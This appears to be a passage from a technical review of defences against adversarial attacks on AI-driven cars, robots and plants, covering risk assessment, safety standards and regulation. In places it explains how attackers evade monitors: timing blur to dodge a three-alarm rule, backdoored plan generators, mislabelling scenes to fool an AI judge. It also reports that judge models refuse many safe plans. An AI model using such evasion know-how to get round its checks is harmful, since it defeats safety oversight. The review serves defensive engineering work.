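However, the researchers had trained the detector on the same three attacks in the same simulator, and it could only answer "clean" or name one of those attacks. They did not test adaptive attacks. They argue that these would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but that argument does not apply to an intruder who alters the images digitally. They also left the car's response to an alarm for future work, so the study does not show that the detector would have prevented any collisions.

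### Seventy-two false alarms an hour

A detector that checks 20 images a second processes 72,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags just 0.1% of clean images, it raises about 72 false alarms an hour, and a car that stopped for each one would be unusable. A test with zero false alarms in 1,780 clean samples doesn't rule this out, because it only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.17%, or 120 false alarms an hour.

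Engineers can combine results over time. If the car reacts only to three alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, a false reaction occurs about once in 14,000 hours (0.001³ × 72,000 images per hour). Waiting for the third image adds only 0.1 seconds.

But errors in successive images tend to occur together. If low sun causes detector errors for a full second at a time, the same 72 errors form between three and four groups of 20, and each group triggers a false reaction.

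An attacker who knows that the rule requires three alarms in a row can also avoid triggering it. Blurring only every fourth image does this, and it still cut Transfuser's score to 18. A rule that reacts to three alarms within any nine images would catch this attack after 0.4 seconds, but it would also react falsely about once every 500 hours if errors are independent. It would still miss an attack on every eleventh image.

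### Checking a robot's plan step by step

A robot can receive a harmful plan even if its cameras work perfectly, for instance from a planning model with a MuTRAP backdoor. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence from the same Binghamton University team that developed MuTRAP. A second language model reviews the plan before the robot carries it out.

PROTEA first removes every object that isn't in the plan from the scene description. The judge then receives one action at a time, along with the current state of the remaining objects and the list of earlier actions. If it considers the action safe, another query to the language model updates the state of the objects. This memory matters because steps that are harmless by themselves can be harmful together. In Patel's example, a robot puts medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away.

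The researchers started with 750 safe household plans and inserted harmful actions, such as pouring detergent into a glass, then emptying the glass into a coffee maker. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

They report recall, the share of harmful plans found, and precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful. They do not report a false-alarm rate, the share of safe plans flagged. The last column shows this rate, calculated assuming the test contained equal numbers of harmful and safe plans. If there were twice as many harmful plans as safe ones, the rates would double. In each cell, the first number is for checking the whole plan at once and the second is for PROTEA.

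| Judge | Recall | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% / 92.4% | 90.2% / 80.7% | 10% / 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% / 85.6% | 96.3% / 75.4% | 3% / 28% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% / 94.6% | 92.9% / 68.9% | 7% / 43% |

For these three judges, checking step by step did not catch more harmful plans, and it caused many more false alarms. The judges often flagged actions that looked suspicious out of context, such as walking towards a rubbish bin, or that were just wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels. At a false-alarm rate of 22%, a robot given 50 safe tasks a day would refuse 11 of them.

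Three other models had done badly when judging whole plans: Phi-4 missed 49% of harmful plans, Mixtral 47% and Llama 3.3 21%. All three found substantially more with PROTEA, though recall does not measure how many safe plans they also rejected. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may perform better.

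Two queries per action also take time. A plan with 30 actions needs about 60, which add a minute if each takes one second.

PROTEA relies on a trustworthy judge and a correct description of the scene. If an attacker causes the camera system to label detergent as milk, pouring it into a coffee maker looks safe. A company that buys the planner and the judge from the same supplier could receive a backdoor in both. The researchers wrote the harmful behaviours by hand and did not search for plans that the judge would miss, so PROTEA has not been tested against an adaptive attack either. They also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, which threw away a container of medicine, but that demonstration did not measure a detection rate.

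### What the published scores leave out

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences for their suitability for autonomous machines. They gave each defence up to one point for each of four qualities: speed, performance against unfamiliar attacks, decisions that people can understand, and low demands on hardware. The final score is the average of the four, multiplied by five.

Only PAD received the full 5.0. Its mark for speed is based on 11 milliseconds per image, but Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds. A buyer would have to measure the delay on the machine's own computer before relying on either figure. PatchCleanser, a certified defence, received full marks for unfamiliar attacks, although the same review rates certified defences as poor against them because their guarantees cover only attacks within fixed limits. The reviewers say that the scores partly reflect their own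 judgement.

The scoring criteria don't cover false alarms, attackers who know the defence, or what the machine does after an alarm. *AD²* could therefore score about 3 out of 5 for its speed, small size and readable output, even if it earned no points for handling unfamiliar attacks. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues conclude that few studies test defences in a closed loop and that protection rarely extends beyond perception to planning and control.

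### A safety function that does not use the model

Because the evidence for these defences is so incomplete, engineers have good reason to add a safety function that works even when the model is completely wrong. A protective stop halts a machine when a person crosses a light barrier or comes too close. Speed-and-separation monitoring, common around industrial robots, adjusts the required distance to the robot's speed:

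*S* = *v*ₕ · (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ · *t*ᵣ + *b* + *c*

*v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time and *t*ₛ the stopping time. *b* is the distance the robot covers while it brakes, and *c* is a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched hand. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds. If the arm covers 0.15 metres while braking and the margin is 0.2 metres, *S* is 1.09 metres. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s and then needs only 0.1 seconds to stop, *S* falls to 0.56 metres. The arm can therefore keep working slowly while someone stands 0.8 metres away.

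Such a function only has to measure how close something is, not recognise a person. Engineers can check a short program with a few numerical inputs far more thoroughly than a neural network that processes millions of possible images. If it runs on its own processor and can cut the power to the motors, neither a patch on the table nor an intruder on the robot's main computer can override it.

Software with no neural network still depends on its own sensor, and the laser attacks on LiDAR defeated such software too. Interfuser has a safety controller that applies fixed rules before the car moves. *AD²* attributes Interfuser's smaller losses to this controller, although the two agents also differ in other ways. But the controller relies on Interfuser's own neural network to predict where other road users are, and constant blur still reduced the score to 1.5. Interfuser was also so cautious that,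 even without an attack, its unnecessary stops made it run out of time after 74% of the route.

An attacker can also trigger the protective stop, for example by leaving an object in front of the scanner. The safety function can't replace checking the robot's plan, because a slow robot can still pour detergent into a coffee maker.

When stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway, the machine needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. A car's backup controller must detect the lane and the vehicles behind, preferably with separate sensors, so it is much harder to verify than a switch that cuts power to a robot arm.

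## How do test results enter safety and security engineering?

Backup controllers and retraining cost money, so a manufacturer has to decide which test results justify them. Carmakers base this decision on a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers identify and rate harm from malfunctions, and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which they do the same for attacks.

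### Four standards for one missed stop sign

A car can miss a stop sign for several reasons, and different standards cover them.

| Standard | Why the car misses the sign | What the engineers produce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A malfunction, such as a memory fault that deletes the sign | Safety goals, each with a required level of rigour | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Nothing is broken, but the camera can't cope with low sun | Evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable | Published 2022 |
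| ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone put stickers on the sign | Risk values and cybersecurity goals | Published August 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The model has a weakness that such conditions expose | Safety requirements for the AI and an argument that it meets them | Published December 2024, due for revision |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure) and how well someone could prevent the harm (controllability). A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If a driverless car runs a stop sign, people may die, stop signs are common and no driver can brake, so the hazard is rated ASIL D, the strictest level. If the car has a driver who can usually brake in time, the rating is ASIL C.

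*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines a HARA and a TARA for camera perception, and its HARA includes errors caused by crafted inputs. Exposure describes how often cars meet stop signs, not how often someone tampers with them, so driving statistics can't supply an exposure rating for an attacker who chooses the junction. Including crafted inputs in the HARA is still useful for rating severity, and severity ratings are easier to carry over to a TARA because the example impact scale in ISO/SAE 21434 uses the severity classes of ISO 26262.

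ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risk but does not prescribe specific technologies or solutions. Manufacturers therefore have to choose their own tests for adversarial patches. Six months before the standard appeared, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and Joint Research Centre recommended regular security assessments of AI components throughout a vehicle's life.

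### Where ISO/PAS 8800 leaves deliberate attacks

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older safety standards. Engineers design the system under ISO 26262, assign safety requirements to its parts and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the parts that use AI, as Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) explain in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*. ISO 21448 also applies if the function depends on complex sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) leaves out ISO 21448 for a model that estimates a battery's charge.

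None of the 15 clauses and eight annexes in the specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a heading about attacks or cybersecurity. Its table of related publications includes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not ISO/SAE 21434. The scope covers unsafe behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", and leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* claims the specification emphasises robust cybersecurity measures, but the table of contents gives little support for this.

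Test results can enter safety engineering indirectly, through robustness requirements. Pavlitska and colleagues list robustness testing and redundancy among the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. An engineer can use a robustness requirement to specify that a sign detector must cope with altered signs, regardless of who altered them. The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) covers how much effort an attacker would need.

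The overview of related standards does not define a handover between safety and security engineering, so a manufacturer should write its own rule. For example, the security team could report every successful attack to the safety team as an insufficiency of the model, and the safety team could report every robustness failure to the security team as a possible attack path.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that they have not done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Attacks make the conversion even harder, because an average error rate on ordinary roads is a poor guide to errors on altered signs.

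### Standards for robots and factories

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. They include requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. For an arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the attack tests mainly show that engineers should not count the model as a safety function. If an adversarial patch could send the arm anywhere within its reach, the fence or scanner has to cover that whole area, not just the arm's usual path. Speed and force limits then have to make the remaining movements acceptably safe.

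Under the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems, plant owners give each zone of the network a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against well-funded specialists). If a test shows that false readings from one controller can stop the process monitor from raising an alarm, as in the WADI experiments, the owner can raise the target level for that controller's zone or connect an independent sensor. The levels don't specify how accurately a model should recognise false readings.

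ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, gives general guidance on AI in safety functions. It classifies AI by its role in the safety function and by how well existing safety standards suit the technology. For Class I, the existing standards are enough. A model that turns camera images directly into arm movements would be unlikely to qualify, since nobody can check it line by line. According to Wooderson and colleagues, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which builds on this report, and ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI, were still in preparation in August 2025. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, explicitly covers data poisoning and adversarial examples.

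### A hidden stop sign, from asset to treatment

Suppose a manufacturer is developing a car that brakes automatically for stop signs and detects them only with its camera. The engineers start the TARA with the asset, which is the software's list of signs ahead. They need to protect its integrity, meaning that the list matches the road. The threat scenario is that someone causes a stop sign to go missing from the list. The resulting damage is a collision with crossing traffic.

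*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) recommends stating which property is lost in the threat scenario and describing the attacker's method in the attack path. The scenario then also covers other methods, such as poisoning the training data, which could also make the AI miss the sign. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) lists data validation and version control as countermeasures against such poisoning.

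Engineers rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe. They rate a possible fatal crash as severe. They then describe the attack path, in which the attacker computes a pattern, prints it and attaches it to the sign. The car does not detect the sign while it still has room to stop, and it enters the junction as another vehicle crosses.

To rate feasibility, the engineers can use a points system from an annex to ISO/SAE 21434, one of three example methods. More points mean a harder attack. The attacker's time counts for up to 19 points, expertise for up to 8, inside knowledge for up to 11, limited opportunity for up to 10 and equipment for up to 9. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. When the impact is severe, these ratings correspond to risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2. *Automating Function-Level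 TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives the same values for high and low feasibility.

The next table applies the system to four situations. The scores are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| What the engineers know | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern fools a public detector, and they assume it also works on the car | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 5 |
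| Such patterns fail on the complete car, so an attacker must extract its model and design a new one | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low | 2 |
| Someone publishes a pattern that works on this car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |
| The same pattern is public, but the car also checks a map of stop signs | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 24 | Low | 3 |

Using a system-level test instead of the model-level result lowers the risk from 5 to 2. Feasibility would have stayed high if the pattern had also made the complete car run the sign. But the failed test only rules out copied patterns, and the 17 points for developing a new one are an estimate. A team that expected development to take one month instead of up to six would assign 4 points, giving a total of 15, medium feasibility and a risk of 4.

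The manufacturer can reduce the risk, share it with another company, retain it, or avoid it by removing the function. To retain a risk rated 2, the manufacturer would record its assumption that no working pattern is public and monitor whether that remains true. The third row shows what happens when the assumption fails.

### Why not just steal the sign?

An attacker could instead remove the stop sign with a spanner. In Florida in 1996, three teenagers died at a junction where the stop sign was no longer standing. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. By this definition, removing the sign dominates computing a pattern for it, so better protection against patterns would not reduce the overall risk while removing the sign remains just as easy.

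Stealing a road sign differs from putting a patterned sticker on it in ways that the five factors don't capture. Human drivers and the road authority may notice a missing sign but ignore one with a sticker for weeks. The sticker also selectively affects cars that run a particular AI model.

A map of stop signs helps against both, and against low sun. If the car prepares to stop whenever the map shows a sign or the camera detects one, an attacker also has to defeat the map check, for instance by sending the passing car a false satellite position. This is why the fourth row of the table has 10 points for opportunity. But the published pattern still works at a junction missing from the map. ISO/SAE 21434 suggests using the highest feasibility among all attack paths, so the overall risk would remain at 5 until the manufacturer also dealt with unmapped junctions, perhaps by making the car slow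 down at each one.

### Why feasibility ratings fit AI poorly

The points measure effort, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) warns against treating feasibility as a probability. An attack success rate has no obvious place in the total. Suppose a pattern hides a sign from the vulnerable model in 1% of approaches, and 200 cars with that model pass each day. If the approaches are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one car misses the sign on the first day. An attacker who wants to hit one particular car has only a 1% chance when it passes. The engineers therefore have to state in the threat scenario whether the attacker is targeting a particular car.

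Publishing an attack can raise its feasibility rating. Breier and Hou show this with a hardware attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a check of the car's software. The first attacker needs months to find the right position and timing, and the attack scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. For someone who follows the published procedure on their own car, it scores 11 points, which means high feasibility. An adversarial patch can be even easier to reproduce, because the follower may need only a printer.

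It is also uncertain whether an attack developed on one system will work on another. In the commercial sign tests, most patterns prepared on public detectors failed on the cars, but two hid a stop sign every time. Without testing the car, a team can't know whether to rate an attacker who copies an existing pattern or an attacker who has to develop a new pattern, and these cases are at opposite ends of the scale in the table.

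Retraining an AI model can make it harder to attack or make an old attack pattern effective again. A rating for an AI model should therefore name the model version, whereas a rating for a steering lock can remain valid for years.

The other two example methods have a different problem. One assigns high feasibility to network attacks, medium to attacks from an adjacent network, low to local access and very low to physical access. The other calculates a score from a general system for software vulnerabilities:

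*E* = 8.22 · *V* · *C* · *P* · *U*

*V* stands for the type of access, *C* for complexity, *P* for the privileges needed and *U* for whether a user has to act. Physical access has a *V* of 0.20, and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so the score cannot exceed 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under both methods, every physical attack gets a very low feasibility rating, however easy it is.

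A sticker on a sign doesn't fit these categories well, because the attacker alters the surroundings and never touches the car. Pavlitska and colleagues rate a similar attack, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road, as high risk. They rate its feasibility as medium because it "needs physical proximity". A team using the simpler access method would have to rate its feasibility as very low if they classified the attack as physical. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and do not come from incident data.

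### Proposed changes and their critics

Criticism of the points system predates its use for AI. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and others from industry, who found that the system gives inconsistent results and that analysts differ widely in how they understand "opportunity". Kamtam and others propose estimating opportunity by simulation.

Another solution, used by smart card certifiers, is to rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. For an attack on a stop sign, designing a working pattern would get one rating and printing it would get another.

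Breier and Hou propose rating hardware attacks from the follower's position and giving no credit for a component's resistance until evidence supports it. The required evidence depends on the damage and on whether the attack extends beyond one vehicle. If the impact is severe and every car stores the same secret, the manufacturer needs test results, not just a supplier's description.

The same reasoning applies to AI models, since a whole fleet often runs identical parameters. But it may sort AI attacks less well than hardware attacks, because researchers have published attacks on so many kinds of model that nearly every camera function could end up in the strictest group. Each retraining would also make the evidence outdated. Breier and Hou tried the method on a reference design and examined ten published attacks, so how much work it would take in a real development project is unknown.

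Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort directly. They poisoned half the training images of a road sign classifier, which reduced its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 1,037 seconds of computing and 21 steps. They concluded that time, steps and computing resources can't be combined into one value, although the points system does something very similar. The measurements leave out gaining access to half of a manufacturer's training data, which is probably the hardest part. Their total for the damage, 4.62, must be wrong, because it is the sum of four values, none of which can exceed 1.

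Another proposal is for carmakers to set a targeted attack feasibility in supplier contracts, which specifies how feasible an attack may remain once the protections are in place, such as "low or below". Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, presents this together with cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly engineers work. He expected the proposal to be published in early 2026, but ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026) was still a draft in July. In the example in ISO/SAE 21434, the assurance level depends on impact and type of access, so physical attacks get the lowest levels. If a manufacturer counts altered road signs as physical attacks, it could do the least work on the attacks that researchers have studied most.

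### What have attackers done outside research?

The best-known interference with robotaxis required no knowledge of AI. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which exploited the cars' caution. A crowd in the city set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. In the points system, the cone attack has high feasibility because a layman can carry it out in a few minutes with standard equipment. With a moderate impact, its risk value is 3, higher than the value of 2 for a specially designed stop sign pattern.

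Attacks on industrial systems have caused more damage, but the best-known cases, including Stuxnet, did not depend on fooling an AI model. In December 2015 intruders in Ukraine took over the controls of electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. In 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers shut the plant down. Engineers rely on this kind of independent protection when an AI model fails.

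Criminals have used adversarial examples against other kinds of AI, and the fraudulent web pages described by Vassilev and colleagues are a confirmed case. No computed pattern caused physical harm in any of the well-known incidents involving vehicles, robots or factories. Researchers made the stickers that misled a Tesla and the signs that fooled production cars.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because investigators may not recognise them. A sticker can disappear before anyone examines the junction, and the car's records may show only that it did not detect a sign. If ten such attacks caused crashes and investigators had a 5% chance of recognising each one, there would be about a 60% chance that they recognised none (0.95¹⁰).

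*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a US order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A car that brakes for a false sign without hitting anything may not appear in those reports.

The record suggests that computed patterns are not yet a common cause of conspicuous accidents. It also supports testing simple attacks first, since real attackers used cones, fire and stolen access. But it is a poor basis for lowering a feasibility rating, because few cars have so far driven without a human ready to correct them, and a car sold today may still be on the road in 15 years.

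### From a test result to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a new pattern hides the stop sign until the test car, travelling at 50 km/h, is 25 metres from the line, and the car crosses the line in eight of ten runs. The table shows how this finding could enter the safety case.

| Step | Content |
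|---|---|
| Requirement for the car | Stop at the line even if someone has altered the sign |
| Requirement for the camera software | Report the sign at least 35 metres before the line |
| Requirement for the planning software | Prepare to stop if the camera or the map reports a sign |
| Test | Attack the repaired car with newly computed patterns, and compare with unaltered signs |
| Evidence | Results with the software version, threat model, speeds and lighting |
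| Claim | An altered sign creates no unreasonable risk at mapped junctions up to 50 km/h |

The 35 metres include about 33 for gentle braking and another two that the car travels while its tracker waits for three images at 20 images a second. A requirement such as "detect 99% of signs" would not guarantee this distance, because a car could detect nearly every sign but too late.

Weaknesses can also be found after a car is on sale. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses discovered during operation as one source of AI safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800.

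Reviewers then look for gaps in the argument. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example in which engineers separately justify an assumption, a reasoning step and a piece of evidence. Here the assumption might be that an attacker can't change the map. The reasoning step is that results from a test site also apply to public roads. The evidence might be 300 runs without a failure. Those runs cover only the patterns tested, so the map check is important to the argument because it still works when the camera misses the sign.

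The safety case has to be updated as the car changes. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument and on revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining. If the map supplier stops updating a region, the claim no longer holds there, even though the camera model is the same and the old test results are still correct.

### When safety and security requirements conflict

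If the car stops whenever either the camera or the map reports a stop sign, false stops become easier to cause, as they do when a camera and a LiDAR are combined this way. An attacker who adds a stop sign to the map for a fast road could make many cars brake there at once. The security team may want the car to ignore map entries that the camera can't confirm, but that would again leave it vulnerable to signs hidden from the camera. As a compromise, the car can slow down gently when the sources disagree and brake fully only as the junction comes into view.

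Updates cause another conflict. After someone publishes a working pattern, the security team wants to install a retrained model immediately, but the safety team first needs to check that the model still recognises pedestrians and ordinary signs. If these checks take six weeks, the car needs a temporary restriction, such as switching off automatic driving at junctions without a map entry.

Mechanics need access to safety equipment to diagnose and reprogram it, but an intruder can use the same access. In the Triton attack, the malware could alter the safety controllers because staff had left a key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. A switch that always blocks changes would be more secure but would delay urgent repairs.

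Some safety mechanisms can also be mistaken for security protection. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results to detect random faults. Breier and Hou report that researchers have disrupted such processors by deliberately injecting faults, even though the processors were certified to ASIL D. An engineer who lists one as a safeguard in a TARA therefore needs evidence from attack tests as well as the safety certification.

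## What do approval rules and product laws require?

Most of the standards described so far are voluntary, but manufacturers must comply with approval rules and product laws to sell a car or robot. As of December 2026, most of these rules and laws only require manufacturers to manage cyber risk in general. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act expressly requires measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, but it does not apply to any product yet. None of the rules in the table specifies a standard attack that an AI model must withstand.

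| Rule | Products | Status in December 2026 | Attacks on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | In force | Not mentioned, but makers must consider all relevant risks |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | In force | Not mentioned |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Vehicles that drive themselves | Awaiting adoption | Left to the maker's safety case |
| GB 44495-2024 | Road vehicles in China | Covers new types since January 2026, existing types from 2028 | Tests cover connections, communication, updates and data |
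| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and other machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covers malicious attempts in general, with AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, but not type-approved cars | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Mentioned in an explanatory recital |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Poisoning and adversarial examples |

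### How a car gets its cybersecurity approval

Under type approval, an authority has to approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN body that writes shared vehicle rules, divides this into two steps. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks until the last car of that type leaves the road. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The authority then examines the vehicle type, including the manufacturer's risk assessment, protective measures and test results. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) likewise separates its audit of the manufacturer from its assessment of the vehicle.

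The authority, or a technical service that tests on its behalf, also tests a sample of the protections, focusing on risks that the manufacturer rated as high in its own assessment. If the manufacturer rates altered signs as very hard to exploit, as two of the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 allow, the authority has little reason to test the protections against them.

After approval, the manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. If its reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. These rules have covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

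A company that supplies only the camera software can't get this approval. The vehicle manufacturer has to identify the risks its suppliers pose and pass security requirements on to them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

UN Regulation 156 requires a similar certified system for software updates. The manufacturer has to protect updates from tampering and check whether each one affects an approved function. A retrained sign detector would need this check, but the regulation does not require new attack tests.

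### Is a sticker on a sign a cyber threat?

Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", but a sticker on a stop sign does not touch any of the car's components. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, such as false satellite signals, compromised updates and interference with sensors. It even mentions using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor, but it does not mention AI models, adversarial inputs or training data.

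The protective measures in the annex don't fit altered signs well either. A car must verify that the messages it receives are authentic, which it can do for a digitally signed radio message but not for light reflected from a sign. Manufacturers must control access to the vehicle to prevent hardware tampering, but an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without access to the vehicle. The suggestion to compare data from different sources is more useful, because a map of stop signs could reveal a sign the camera missed.

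Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". Researchers have made a commercial car fail to detect a stop sign, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such attacks are irrelevant. It would then have to take proportionate measures and test them sufficiently, but the regulation does not define "sufficient" for an AI model. A backdoor planted by a supplier fits the annex more easily, because the annex includes software "engineered to enable an attack".

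### Cars that drive themselves

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving. Draft Regulation 185, the one meant for type approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027.

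The regulation covers systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that require a driver to take over on request, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation does not cover cars that recognise signs only to assist the driver.

The approach relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative explained at a UN session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must show their simulations and track tests are credible, and that vehicles must record safety data. Authorities may also ask for demonstrations or further tests, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global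 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says of the parallel global technical regulation. An authority could therefore request an attack test.

The UN groups are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal to make any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the car's onboard computers) reportable, even if nobody has compromised the unit. This wording might not cover a car that ran an altered stop sign while its computers worked normally, although a resulting crash could be reportable for other reasons.

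The European Union already has separate type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They require performance tests and evidence from the manufacturer that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 also requires a cybersecurity management system, but adds technical requirements with specified test methods. These tests are much closer to conventional penetration testing than to an attack on a camera model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's representative said at the UN that its rules for automated driving build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

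In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale. None of these standards is comparable to Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, so it would usually deal with a vulnerable AI model after people had bought the car. A 2025 Commerce Department rule restricts certain connected-car software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, but it doesn't set requirements for how well an AI model resists attack.

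The United States helped write the global technical regulation and announced that it would publish the draft for public comment. Such a regulation binds American manufacturers only once the government writes it into national law.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* has separate rules for natural disturbances, such as low sun, and deliberate attacks, such as stickers meant to mislead an AI system. The robustness rule requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by their surroundings. The cybersecurity rule covers attempts by unauthorised people to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". Providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, must take measures "where appropriate" against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks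 on confidentiality.

Since the rule covers altered outputs, a model-level attack can matter even if the machine remains safe. But the measures only have to suit the circumstances and risks, so a provider could argue that a model needs less protection if an independent scanner can stop the machine.

Article 15 does not specify a tolerable attack success rate. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds the provider set in advance, and Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested. Providers therefore have to test, but they can choose the attacks. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, interprets the duty as requiring documented stress and cybersecurity tests, with updates when necessary. It treats the thoroughness of those tests as a judgement that depends on context. Violations can lead to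 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard these provisions are to put into practice and how standards and benchmarks could help. The draft standard prEN 18282 should provide some of the missing detail.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The first annex of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B only if the product's own law includes them. Cars belong to Section B, so only a few articles of the Act apply to them, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission has to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but carmakers do not have to comply with Article 15 directly.

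The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The requirements to be carried over include Article 15 but not Article 25, which requires model suppliers to agree to give providers the technical access they need. Unless the Commission adds such a duty, a robot manufacturer that wants to run white-box tests on a supplier's model will have to negotiate access to it.

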